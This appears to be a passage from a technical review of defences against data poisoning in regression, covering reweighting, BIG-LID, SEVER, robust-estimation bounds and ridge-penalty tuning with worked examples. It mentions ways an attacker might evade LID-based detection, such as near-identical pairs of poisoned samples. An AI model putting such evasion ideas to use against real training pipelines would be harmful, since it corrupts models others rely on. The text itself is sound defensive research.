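Lin, Roy and colleagues, in *Model Residuals as Shields*, apply this idea to regression on electricity grid data. They use kernel ridge regression, which fits a ridge model to transformed features so that it can follow curves. They fit the model with a weight between 0 and 1 on each sample, then adjust the weights to maximise the model's average error on the low-weight samples. The derivative of the fit with respect to a weight has the same form as before, H⁻¹x_i r_i, but they use it to raise the error on suspected samples rather than lower it on trusted ones. After 3,500 steps, they round every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the method a form of trimming.

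The objective identifies the right sample in the four-point example. If the defender suspects only the poisoned sample, (10,−10), the line through the others has a slope of 1 and the error on the suspected sample is 400. Any division that keeps the poisoned sample scores at most 33. But the method starts with equal weights, and with no ridge penalty, its first step lowers the weight of (3,3) and raises that of the poisoned sample. Without trusted data, the search relies only on residuals from the poisoned line, so masking can steer it to the wrong samples, as it does with TRIM.

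The method still did well on most of the grid data, which had 8,000 to 10,000 clean samples per dataset. Under the attack by Müller and colleagues on simulated grid-stability data, it found every poisoned sample at poisoning rates from 10% to 40%, with no false alarms. iTRIM also found them all at rates up to 30%, but only 7.4% at 40%. When Lin and colleagues added random noise to the responses in household energy data, their method found at most 1.4% of the altered samples, while iTRIM found 22% to 27%. Much of that noise was small and did little harm.

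At a poisoning rate of 50%, either half of the data could be the clean one. In that case, Lin and colleagues fit a model to each half and use ten clean validation samples to choose between the models and set the ridge penalty. On the stability data, the resulting MSE was 1.8 times that of a model fitted to the clean data alone, compared with 63 times for iTRIM. Ten samples can be enough to choose between two very different models, even though they are far too few to train one.

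### BIG-LID

Weerasinghe and colleagues combine a validation set with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which tends to be high for isolated samples. Their 2021 defence, BIG-LID, is for nonlinear regression. It first fits the model to all the training data, then repeats these steps a fixed number of times:

1. Compute how strongly the validation error responds to a small change in each training sample's features and response, and select the samples with the strongest effect.
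2. Look up the LIDs of the selected samples and fit two overlapping normal distributions to their logarithms. Suspect the samples that most probably belong to the distribution with the higher LIDs.
3. Add these to a list of suspects, give every suspect the same low weight and refit the model.
4. Record the validation error and keep the model if its error is the lowest so far.

The method includes Step 1 because poisoned samples are rare. When 10% of the training data is poisoned, the LIDs of the poisoned samples form a small bump in the distribution beside a much larger one. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that poisoned samples make up a much larger share of the influential samples than of the full training set, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The step uses only the size of each sample's effect, not its sign, so the validation set can identify influential samples, but the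 LIDs are needed to tell which of them are harmful.

In the four-point example, with the trusted sample at (1,1), the two most influential samples are (10,−10) and (3,3). Their LIDs, calculated from the features as before, are 8.13 and 0.94. BIG-LID's rule correctly identifies the poisoned sample, which the group's earlier N-LID defence left at full weight.

The tests used data on house prices, heart disease and household appliance energy use. The attack started from copies of clean samples and could move each one only a limited distance, so it did far less damage than the attacks on linear models in earlier sections. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the undefended model's MSE rose by 24.4% on House, 28.8% on Heart Disease and 7.4% on Appliances. BIG-LID did better than the other defences in most tests, and at 6% poisoning it kept the increase below 5% on House and Appliances. TRIM, RANSAC and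 Huber regression were usually worse than no defence at all.

Weerasinghe and colleagues think TRIM did badly because it removed clean samples that a nonlinear model needed. BIG-LID also flags clean samples. After 80 rounds, it had flagged over half of the poisoned samples, most of them early on, but it kept flagging clean ones at a steady rate. Removing the flagged samples raised the overall MSE, so the researchers gave them low weights instead. They report no figures comparing the two approaches.

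Leverage may explain why low weights worked better than deletion. In a flexible model, a clean sample may be the only one in its region and so have very high leverage. Such a sample keeps much of its influence at a low weight but loses all of it if the defender deletes it. A poisoned sample with high leverage also keeps much of its influence at a low weight, so low weights are a good choice only if the poisoned samples can't lie far from the clean data, as was the case in these tests.

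Keeping the model with the lowest validation error limits the harm from treating too many clean samples as poisoned. But the published pseudocode doesn't include the undefended model among the candidates, so BIG-LID always returns a model with some samples downweighted, even if nobody has attacked the data. Adding the undefended model to the comparison would take no extra effort.

### The adaptive attack

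Weerasinghe and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about BIG-LID. This attacker maximises the validation error minus a constant times the sum of the poisoned samples' LIDs, to do damage while keeping the LIDs low. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the MSE rose by less than 1% on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that BIG-LID "makes adaptive attacks impractical".

Their explanation is that the LID depends on which samples are a point's nearest neighbours. The attacker computes the gradient for the current neighbours, but these change as the point moves, so following the gradient doesn't reliably lower the LID. They cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) in support.

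That paper did find that gradients fail on LID, but it drew the opposite conclusion about security. It studied images that an attacker has altered to fool a trained classifier. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) had found in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that such images have much higher LIDs than normal ones, and had trained a detector on the difference. They also tried an attack that penalised high LIDs, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and altered images until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong answer. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. They concluded that LID "is not adequate as a defense".

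*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) supports the same conclusion. The detectors usually caught less than half of the altered images on CIFAR-10, even when they had trained on the same attack at the same confidence level. Adding altered images of several confidence levels to the training data made detection worse.

These results show that one failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of security, because the attacker may have used a poor method. They concern images at test time, however, so they don't show that an attacker can defeat BIG-LID. Weerasinghe and colleagues compare the rise of less than 1% under the adaptive attack with rises of 24%, 7% and 29% under the ordinary attack on an undefended model, but they don't say whether the model in the adaptive test was defended. If it was undefended, the adaptive attack was too weak to test any defence. If it was defended,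 the right comparison is with the ordinary attack against BIG-LID.

An attacker might also lower the LID without gradients by adding poisoned samples in near-identical pairs, since one very close neighbour can sharply lower the estimate. BIG-LID estimates each LID from a random subset of the training data, which would often leave out the other half of a pair, but an attacker could get around that with larger clusters. Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test this attack.

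### Poisoned, scarce or unrepresentative validation data

Zeng and colleagues' method needs no validation set, and Lin and colleagues' needs one only at poisoning rates of 50% or more. All the other methods depend on one. The simplest way to get one is to hold back a random part of the training data, but that part will contain about the same share of poison as the rest. The undefended model already comes close to minimising the error on this mixture, so the gradient of the validation error is close to zero apart from sampling noise, and the derivatives give almost no information about which samples to trust.

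One poisoned validation sample can outweigh many clean ones. If the validation set in the four-point example contains both (1,1) and (10,−10), the derivative for the poisoned training sample changes from +0.76 to −4.91. The defender would then raise the poisoned sample's weight and lower the weight of (3,3), whose derivative is now +3.16. The validation set would need 15 samples at (1,1) to make the poisoned sample's derivative positive again.

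Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Weight-Net with 100 validation images from CIFAR-10, after 20% of the training images were given random wrong labels. Accuracy was 70.0% without a defence and 91.2% with a clean validation set. With 20 mislabelled validation images, it fell to 81.8%, which still preserved about half of the improvement. Other kinds of defence were much more fragile. A detector of poisoned images caught 99.95% of them with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.1% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

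Having people check the validation data doesn't fully solve this. In the same study, people were good at spotting wrong labels, though they missed some. When an attack changed only the images, they did little better than chance. A hospital could instead measure a few patients itself to get samples that no outside contributor has touched.

A trusted validation set will usually be small. The validation error depends only on the predictions for the validation samples, so parameter changes that leave those predictions the same don't affect it. With 50 trusted patients, the 168 parameters of the Warfarin model could move in at least 118 independent directions without changing the validation error. In their 2026 tests, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that DUTI generally did well thanks to its trusted data but did poorly on Boston Housing, possibly because of this limit. DUTI had eight trusted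 samples for the 13 features in that dataset, but more trusted samples than features in the other three.

A small validation set also lets the weights fit its noise. If measurement error made the trusted sample in the four-point example (1, 0.5), minimising the validation error would give the poisoned sample a weight of 0.047. The slope would then be 0.5 and the validation error zero.

The validation samples must also come from the places where the poison does damage. Every line through the origin fits a trusted sample at (0,0) exactly, so all the derivatives are zero. Trusted patients without a rare gene variant would likewise give no information about poison that affects only patients who have it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model can disagree with trusted samples even when the training responses are correct. This happens if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship,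 or if the trusted samples lie where there is little training data. DUTI would then flag correct responses.

Weerasinghe and colleagues do not say whether BIG-LID's validation set is clean. They call DUTI's validation set "trusted" but list their own only as an input, and they say that BIG-LID makes no assumptions about the attack or the dataset. If the set is clean, BIG-LID had an advantage over TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression, none of which uses trusted data, and it is unsuitable for a defender who has none. If the set came from the poisoned data, BIG-LID selected influential samples and chose the final model using an error that the attacker could influence. The published results can't show how BIG-LID performs in both cases.

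## What can be proved about a reweighted fit?

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, while an experiment covers only the attacks it tests. The proof holds only for data that meet its assumptions. Most of the results below also leave out a constant factor, so they show how the error grows with the poisoning rate without giving its exact size.

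### What the attacker can change

A contamination model defines what an attacker can do to the data. In Huber's model (1964), each sample is clean with probability 1 − ε and otherwise has its features and response drawn from a distribution that the attacker chooses. The attacker can't change the clean samples. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a harsher model called strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects a clean dataset and then replaces any fraction ε of the samples. The attacker can therefore remove the clean samples that would do most to correct the fit, such as the few patients with a rare gene variant. Published attacks mostly add samples, which is closer to Huber's model.

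In other models, the attacker can change only the responses. An oblivious attacker adds errors that are independent of the features, as a faulty sensor might. An adaptive attacker chooses the errors after seeing the features. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues compare the lowest error any method can achieve under each model, where error is the distance between the fitted and true parameters. They assume d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and normal noise with standard deviation σ in the clean responses. N is the total number of samples.

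| What the attacker can corrupt | Best achievable error | Does it vanish as N grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, obliviously | σ√(d/N)/(1 − ε) | Yes |
| Responses, adaptively, with the same probability ε at every x | σ(√(d/N) + ε/√log(Nε²/d + e)) | Yes, but very slowly |
| Responses, adaptively, in samples of the attacker's choice | σ(√(d/N) + ε) | No |
| Features and responses | σ(√(d/N) + ε) | No |

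A guarantee against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to stronger kinds. According to *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (2020), several well-known methods from 2015 to 2019 tolerate corruption only in the responses. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) prove an error bound for time series, but only if the attacker chooses which time points to corrupt without seeing the data.

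### Why half is the limit

No method can guarantee a bounded error once half of the samples are poisoned. Suppose the clean half follows a line of slope 1, and the attacker adds another half with the same features and noise but a slope of 1,000. If the true slope had been 1,000, another attacker could have produced the same dataset by adding samples with a slope of 1. A method that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so its slope estimate is wrong by at least 499.5 in one of them, and the attacker can make this error arbitrarily large by choosing a steeper slope.

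Trusted data can show which of the two lines is the clean one, which is why Lin and colleagues needed ten clean samples at a poisoning rate of 50%. An oblivious attacker can't make the poisoned responses follow a second line, because those responses would have to depend on the features. The first row of the table therefore allows poisoning rates close to 1.

### The best achievable error

An attacker who controls less than half of the samples can still use the same trick on a smaller scale. Two normal distributions of responses with standard deviation σ and means 0.28σ apart overlap so much that an attacker who controls 10% of the samples can make them look identical by placing those samples where the distributions differ. No method can then guarantee an error below 0.14σ in estimating the true mean, however much data is available.

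The same reasoning gives the term σε in regression. This error remains however much data is collected, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. The other term, σ√(d/N), is the ordinary error from estimating d coefficients from noisy responses. The two terms are equal when N = d/ε², which is 10,000 samples for 100 features and a poisoning rate of 10%. Collecting many more samples than that brings little improvement.

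One way to reach this error is to maximise regression depth, which Rousseeuw and Hubert introduced in 1999. The depth of a candidate θ is the smallest share of samples, over all directions v in feature space, for which (vᵀx_i)r_i is at least zero. At the true parameters, positive and negative residuals balance in every direction, so the depth is about one half, and a small share of poisoned samples can't change it much.

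For a line through the origin, the deepest fit is the median of the slopes y_i/x_i. In the four-point example, the slopes are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the fitted slope is 1. It stays at 1 if the attacker adds a second copy of (10,−10), because each sample counts once in the median regardless of its leverage. With many features, however, the method has to search every direction, and no known algorithm can do that in a reasonable time.

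### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues avoid that search in their defence, SEVER, by computing a single suspicious direction from the data:

1. Fit the model to the remaining samples, which at first means all of them.
2. Compute each sample's gradient, r_i x_i, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient per row.
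4. Score each sample by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. Stop if the total score is below a threshold. Otherwise, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every sample that scores at least that much, and return to step 1.

In step 5, SEVER removes each sample with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. A soft version instead multiplies each sample's weight by the probability that SEVER would have kept it, 1 − score/maximum. The SEVER experiments used a simpler rule that removed a fixed share of the samples, those with the highest scores, in each of a few rounds.

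With one feature there is only one direction, so the score is the squared gradient. The table shows one step of the soft version on the four points, starting from the line fitted without the defence.

| Sample | Residual | Gradient | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.1 | 0.995 |
| (2,2) | 3.51 | 7.02 | 49.2 | 0.918 |
| (3,3) | 5.26 | 15.79 | 249.3 | 0.587 |
| (10,−10) (poisoned) | −2.46 | −24.56 | 603.3 | 0 |

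The refitted slope is 1. The poisoned sample scores highest despite masking, because its gradient is its small residual times a feature value of 10. The clean sample (3,3) loses 41% of its weight, which does no harm here because the clean points lie exactly on a line.

A short calculation shows why this works more generally. Let g be the average gradient of the clean samples at the fitted parameters. If g is zero, the fit is the one that the clean samples would have given on their own, so the size of g measures the damage. In a fit without a ridge penalty, all the gradients add up to zero. The poisoned gradients must therefore average −g(1 − ε)/ε. At a poisoning rate of 10%, that is nine times the clean average, in the opposite direction. The variance of all the gradients in the direction of g is then at least

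‖g‖²(1 − ε)/ε.

Rearranging this shows that if the gradients have a variance of at most V in every direction, then ‖g‖ is at most √(Vε/(1 − ε)). Poisoned samples therefore can't shift the fit far without creating a direction of high variance, which step 3 checks for. The full proof also has to account for the clean samples that the filter removes.

Scoring gradients along one direction matters when there are many features. If clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 500 directions, a typical one has a length of about √500, or 22, so a poisoned gradient of length 10 doesn't stand out by length. But if many poisoned gradients point the same way, each has a component of 10 along that direction, compared with about 1 for a typical clean gradient.

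The argument weakens as the poisoning rate rises, because each poisoned sample needs a smaller gradient. A second copy of (10,−10) raises the rate to 40%. The undefended slope is then −0.869, and each copy has a gradient of −13.08. The clean sample (3,3) now has the highest score, with a gradient of 16.82. The soft step cuts its weight to zero and leaves each poisoned copy with 0.395, so the slope moves to −0.899, further from the correct value. SEVER's random rule does better because, although it always removes (3,3), it has a 59% chance of removing both poisoned copies while keeping at least one clean sample.

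### What SEVER's theorem assumes

SEVER's main theorem holds under strong contamination, so it covers attackers who know the defence. It assumes that, at every θ the fit could reach, the clean samples' gradients have variance at most s² in every direction and their average is within s√ε of the population average. Then, with probability at least 90%, SEVER stops at parameters where the population's gradient is at most of order s√ε. The number of features doesn't appear in this bound. The theorem applies to the parameters SEVER returns, whereas TRIM's theorem applies to a global optimum that TRIM may not find.

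The theorem applies to linear regression if the noise is independent of the features, the features vary enough in every direction, and their fourth moments are bounded, which limits how often extreme values can occur. The error in the parameters is then of order σ√ε. Gradients spread out more as θ moves away from its true value, so the proof relies on running SEVER repeatedly on a shrinking range of parameters.

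The proof also requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples. For the 167 features of the Warfarin data and a poisoning rate of 20%, that is more than three trillion, while the dataset has 5,700 patients. SEVER may well work with far fewer samples, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Real data can break each of the other assumptions too. If doses are harder to predict for some groups of patients than for others, the noise depends on the features. A rare gene variant breaks the condition on fourth moments. For a feature that equals 1 in a share q of patients and 0 in the rest, the fourth moment divided by the square of the second is 1/q. If 1% of patients have the variant, this ratio is 100, compared with 3 for a normally distributed feature. With the features scaled to equal variance, the theorem then requires the poisoning rate to be below some constant times q. This limit makes sense because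 an attacker who can replace more than 1% of the data could replace every patient who has the variant.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues also point out that real datasets often have a few directions in which the gradients vary a lot and many in which they vary little. The value of s has to cover the largest of these variances, which weakens the guarantee. SEVER could also mistake a direction of natural variation for a sign of poisoning and discard the clean samples at its extremes. They suggest learning a better set of features first, perhaps from data known to be clean.

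### Soft weights and mirror descent

The theory of soft weights is most advanced for a simpler task, estimating the mean of a set of vectors when some are poisoned. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, study weights that add up to 1, with none larger than 1/(N − k), where k is slightly more than the number of poisoned samples. This cap prevents a few samples from receiving all the weight. Multiplying the weights by N − k gives sample weights between 0 and 1 that add up to N − k, much like those Liu and colleagues allowed in trimmed regression.

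The aim is to find weights that make the variance of the weighted data small in every direction. Each step finds the direction of greatest variance, scores the samples along it and moves weight from samples with high scores to samples with low scores. Mirror descent is a family of such updates that differ in how they measure distance between the old and new weights. A closely related update multiplies each sample's weight by one minus a small multiple of its score, then rescales the weights to satisfy the cap.

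Oliveira and colleagues prove that four methods of this kind reach the best possible error if the defender knows the covariance of the clean vectors, or if the clean vectors vary equally in all directions. The defender doesn't need to know how common extreme values are. If the covariance is unknown, an additional error of order √ε times the largest standard deviation remains.

These results require k/N to be below one third. Above that, a search of this kind can get stuck at weights arbitrarily far from the best ones, according to earlier work cited by Oliveira and colleagues. They saw the same threshold in their own numerical experiments. A method based on gradual reweighting can therefore fail well before the theoretical limit of one half.

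Oliveira and colleagues prove nothing about regression and mention it only as a task that uses mean estimation. Fitting a regression by gradient descent requires the average gradient at each step, which a defender can estimate robustly. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues analyse an algorithm that does this with any robust mean estimator whose error is of order s√ε. The mirror descent methods could be used as that estimator, provided their guarantee holds at every θ reached during the descent.

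But they would probably not improve on SEVER's σ√ε. Their better rate requires knowing the covariance of the clean vectors, which here are gradients. That covariance depends on the distance between θ and the true parameters, and the defender doesn't know that distance.

### What an efficient algorithm can achieve

The ratio of σ√ε to the floor of σε grows as the poisoning rate ε falls. At a rate of 1%, they are 0.1σ and 0.01σ, ignoring constants. Whether an efficient algorithm can close the gap depends on how much the defender knows about the features.

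*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for independent, normally distributed features with equal variance. Its error is of order σε log(1/ε), and it needs about d/ε² samples. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) removes the logarithmic factor from the error under Huber's weaker contamination model.

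If the defender doesn't know the covariance of the features, they can estimate it robustly first, but that takes on the order of d² samples. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that efficient algorithms with substantially fewer samples can't achieve an error below σ√ε. For the Warfarin data, d² is about 28,000, five times the number of patients.

The evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages of functions of the samples, each given with limited precision. This class includes gradient descent and many other standard methods, but an algorithm outside it might still succeed.

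Correlated features make the problem harder. Let κ be the largest variance of the features in any direction divided by the smallest. An error in the parameters along a low-variance direction hardly changes the predictions, so it produces only a small gradient, which a modest amount of poison can hide. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) explains that robust gradient descent converges only if the poisoning rate ε is below about 1/κ², which is around 1% when κ = 10.

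Their algorithm tolerates a poisoning rate ε of up to about 1/κ, has an error of order σ√(εκ) and needs about d/ε⁴ samples. They show that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do substantially better without queries that take on the order of d² samples to answer. They also give evidence that once εκ is large, efficient algorithms need about the smaller of dε²κ² and d²ε² samples to do much better than guessing that every coefficient is zero. With 1,000 features, a poisoning rate of 10% and κ = 100, that would be about 10,000 samples.

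With clean features, the floor falls only slowly as the dataset grows. With 100 features and a poisoning rate of 10%, a million samples reduce the poisoning term in the second row of the table by a factor of 2.2, and a hundred million reduce it by a factor of 3.0. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues found that an earlier paper had mistakenly ruled out any such gain because the attack in its proof also changed the features.

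The evidence that efficient algorithms can't achieve even this gain again concerns statistical queries. To get the error k times below σε, a statistical query algorithm would need either a number of samples that grows like d raised to a power proportional to k², or an exponential number of queries. The same barrier applies to tests based on low-degree polynomials, another broad class of efficient methods.

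Median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals, already achieves σ(√(d/N) + ε) in this setting, and standard software can solve it quickly. It fails if the attacker can also choose the features. For a line through the origin, the fitted slope is the weighted median of the slopes y_i/x_i, with weights |x_i|. In the four-point example, the clean samples have a total weight of six and the poisoned sample has a weight of ten, so the fitted slope is −1.

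### Sources of unequal reliability

All of these results assume that the defender doesn't know in advance which samples are more likely to be poisoned. A hospital that combines its own measurements with records from outside contributors has some of this knowledge. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies how to use it. In the paper's model, each sample i is corrupted independently with a known probability q_i, and the attacker can then choose both the features and the response of a corrupted sample.

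If the weights w_i add up to 1, the squared error of their weighted estimator is at most of order

σ²[(Σw_i q_i)² + dΣw_i²].

The first term is the square of the share of weight the defender expects to fall on corrupted samples. The second is the effect of noise, which grows when the weight is concentrated on a few samples. With equal weights and equal corruption rates, the sum becomes ε² + d/N, which matches the optimal rate above. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best weights fall linearly as q_i rises and are zero beyond a cut-off.

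Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of its own, 1% of them corrupted, and 9,000 from contributors, 20% of them corrupted. The model has ten features, and σ is 1.

| Weighting | Corruption term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records equal | 0.0328 | 0.0010 | 0.0338 |
| Hospital's records only | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| Best weights | 0.0018 | 0.0069 | 0.0087 |

The best scheme gives each contributor's record 2.3% of the weight of a hospital record. This is only slightly better than discarding the contributors' records, while treating all records equally is far worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove more generally that, when there are few features, using only the samples below a suitable corruption rate is as good as any method, up to a constant factor. With many features, their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d, so more refined weights might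 do considerably better. The defender needs only upper estimates of the corruption rates that are within a constant factor of the true rates.

If the corruption rates are known, a fit can still be accurate when more than half the samples are corrupted. For example, if a few samples have a corruption rate of zero and nearly all the rest are corrupted, the trusted samples can be used to choose which pattern in the remaining data to follow. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is too pessimistic in this case, because it grows with the number of features, while the bounds for earlier methods do not.

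The bound doesn't carry over to a weighted least squares fit that uses these weights, because it applies to a weighted form of regression depth, in which a sample's influence is limited to its weight. In least squares, a contributor's record with enough leverage could still dominate the fit at a weight of 0.023. Weighted depth is as hard to compute as the original when there are many features, and the researchers tested their weights only for estimating means from synthetic data.

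## What does the ridge penalty add to reweighting?

Many weighting defences finish by fitting a ridge regression, where the weights and the ridge penalty λ both limit how far a poisoned sample can move the coefficients. Lowering the weights also makes the penalty stronger relative to the squared-error term.

### Lower weights make the penalty heavier

Suppose a defence multiplies every weight by the same number k. The fit then minimises

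(k/N) Σ β_i r_i² + λ‖ω‖².

Dividing the whole expression by k leaves the minimum in the same place and gives

(1/N) Σ β_i r_i² + (λ/k)‖ω‖².

Multiplying every weight by k therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by k. Halving all the weights does not change a fit without a penalty, but in ridge regression it is equivalent to doubling λ.

With the four points, for example, adding a penalty of 6θ² to the weighted sum of squares (so Nλ = 6) gives a slope of Σβ_i x_i y_i / (Σβ_i x_i² + 6).

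| Weight of the poisoned sample | Weight of each clean sample | Slope | MSE on the three clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.72 | 13.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The penalty alone barely improves the slope, which was −0.75 without it. A heavier penalty wouldn't repair the fit, because with a penalty of Pθ² and full weights the slope is −86/(114 + P), which approaches zero as P grows but stays negative. Removing the poisoned sample brings the slope to 0.70, and the remaining error comes from the penalty. Halving the clean weights as well discards no information, because the clean samples still count equally, but it lowers the slope to 0.54. Reducing the penalty from 6 to 3 would bring the slope back to 0.70.

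Real defences lower some clean weights more than others, and the extra shrinkage is worst where data are scarce. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a common gene variant, 10 have a rare one, and Nλ is 10. Ignoring the intercept and any correlation between features, ridge regression multiplies a variant's coefficient by W/(W + 10), where W is the total weight of the patients who have it. At full weight, the common variant keeps 98% of its effect and the rare one 50%. If a defence gives all these patients a weight of 0.1, the common variant keeps 83% and the rare one 9%.

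The same equivalence holds for other penalties. Weerasinghe and colleagues note that their weights also work with LASSO and with elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. Both can set coefficients to exactly zero, so low weights could remove a feature from the model.

### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights also make the fit noisier. If the responses have independent noise with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σβ_i²/(Σβ_i)². An ordinary average of m samples has variance σ²/m, so the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary one of

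(Σβ_i)² / Σβ_i²

samples. This number is the effective sample size. It applies approximately to the coefficients of a regression without a penalty, provided the weights are unrelated to the features. Multiplying every weight by k leaves it unchanged. The average weight therefore determines how much heavier the penalty becomes, and the variation among the weights determines how much precision the fit loses.

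Both effects appear in the three curves Weerasinghe and colleagues tried for converting N-LID scores into weights. The table assumes 840 clean samples with evenly spread scores that are unrelated to the features.

| Curve | Average weight | Equivalent change in λ | Effective sample size | Best λ as a share of the best λ at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0.67 | × 1.5 | 700 | 80% |
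| Linear | 0.50 | × 2.0 | 630 | 67% |
| Convex | 0.21 | × 4.7 | about 400 | 45% |

With the convex curve, the standard errors are about 44% larger, and the penalty acts as if λ were almost five times as large. A defender who keeps the λ that suited the unweighted data will therefore shrink the coefficients too much.

The last column comes from a short calculation for one feature. Let θ* be the true slope, A = Σβ_i x_i² and C = Σβ_i² x_i². With a penalty of Pθ², the expected squared error of the slope is

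(σ²C + P²θ*²) / (A + P)²,

which is lowest at P = (σ²/θ*²)(C/A). The ratio C/A is 1 at full weight and never exceeds 1, so on clean data, lowering the weights never calls for a heavier penalty. If every weight equals k, the ratio is k, which exactly cancels the extra shrinkage. With trimming, the ratio stays at 1, so the best value of Nλ doesn't change. For the convex curve it is 0.45, higher than the average weight of 0.21, because the noisier fit benefits from some extra shrinkage.

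The effective sample size ignores leverage. If the defender removes (3,3) as well as the poisoned sample from the four points, instead of the poisoned sample alone, the effective sample size falls from 3 to 2, but the variance of the unpenalised slope rises almost threefold, from σ²/14 to σ²/5. A large effective sample size also doesn't mean that the fit is safe, since the undefended model always has the largest one possible.

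### How far poisoned samples can move the coefficients

The ridge penalty offers most protection in directions where the features vary little. The singular values of X measure this variation along a set of perpendicular directions. To get the coefficient along a direction with singular value s, ridge regression takes the matching component of the responses and multiplies it by

s / (s² + Nλ).

Without a penalty, this factor is 1/s, so a small change in the responses can have a very large effect when s is close to zero. The penalty keeps the factor at or below 1/(2√(Nλ)), whatever features the attacker chooses.

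Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use this factor to bound every coefficient of a poisoned ridge model. For responses between 0 and 1, and writing λ for what is Nλ here, they show that no coefficient can exceed

s/(s² + λ) · (‖y⁰‖ + √p + (Σy_i⁰ + p)/√(n + p))

in size, where y⁰ contains the n clean responses and p is the number of poisoned samples. Their theorem describes s as the largest singular value of the clean features, but the proof uses the smallest. Adding samples can't lower the smallest singular value, so the attacker can't make s smaller. The argument also needs s² to be at least λ, because only then does the factor fall as s rises. Otherwise, the general limit of 1/(2√λ) has to replace it.

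The theorem's purpose is to give an optimisation solver a finite range to search, and as a guarantee for a defender it is weak. A simpler bound shows why. If the responses lie between 0 and 1 and the model has an unpenalised intercept, centring leaves a response vector of length at most √N/2. Multiplying by the largest possible factor gives

‖ω‖ ≤ 1/(4√λ).

At λ = 0.01, the limit is 2.5. For a feature that also ranges from 0 to 1, a coefficient of that size could change the prediction by 2.5 times the full range of the responses. At λ = 1, the limit is 0.25, which would restrict the attacker much more but might also prevent an accurate fit to clean data. The limit is proportional to the square root of the average sample weight, so reducing the weights tightens it slowly.

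Experiments also suggest that larger penalties weaken attacks. On house-price data, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues compared their method of choosing poisoned numerical features with an earlier one, using λ from 0.001 to 10. Their method's advantage shrank as the penalty grew.

Weerasinghe and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴ when testing BIG-LID, their defence for nonlinear regression, and found that the attack did less damage as λ grew. They explain that a small λ allows a flexible curve, which poisoned samples can bend more easily. But they measured damage as the percentage increase in MSE over a ridge model trained on clean data. If that model used the same λ, a very large λ would make both models similarly inaccurate, and the increase would be small. The test therefore doesn't show which λ gives the most accurate predictions.

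### Choosing λ with trusted data

Researchers studying poisoning often choose λ on clean data and keep it fixed however many poisoned samples they add, as Guedes-Ayala and colleagues did. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) argues that this gives an "overly pessimistic" picture, because a defender with trusted data could respond to the attack by raising λ.

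They tested this with logistic regression, which predicts which of two classes a sample belongs to, on pairs of image classes such as handwritten zeros and eights. In their set-up, the attacker moves the poisoned samples to raise the model's loss on a trusted validation set, while the defender adjusts λ to lower the same loss. They compared the result with attacks on models that kept λ fixed:

- With a very small λ, or the best λ for clean data, the error rose sharply as the attacker added samples.
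- With a very large λ, the error hardly rose, but it was already high without an attack.
- When the defender learned λ from trusted data, the error was as low on clean data as with the best clean λ, and it rose much less under attack.

Testing with a fixed λ can therefore make poisoning look more or less harmful than it is. If λ was chosen on clean data, the measured damage is greater than it would be for a defender who retunes λ. A model with a very large λ looks robust if only the increase in error is reported.

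*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, a follow-up by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), extended the tests to neural networks and the LASSO penalty. It used 5,000 training images, 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and poisoning rates of up to 35%. In logistic regression, the learned λ rose with the poisoning rate and then levelled off. Tuning λ helped neural networks more than logistic regression, which fits Weerasinghe and colleagues' finding that flexible models are easier to poison.

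More trusted data did not always help. With a learned λ, smaller trusted sets gave lower test error on two of the three image datasets and higher error on the third. The attacker in these tests also knew the trusted samples, and a larger set helps the attacker find poisoned samples that do damage beyond that set.

All of these experiments concern classification. In logistic regression, a sample's influence on the coefficients has an upper limit that depends only on its features, whereas in least squares the influence also grows with the residual. The benefit of tuning λ could therefore be quite different in least-squares regression.

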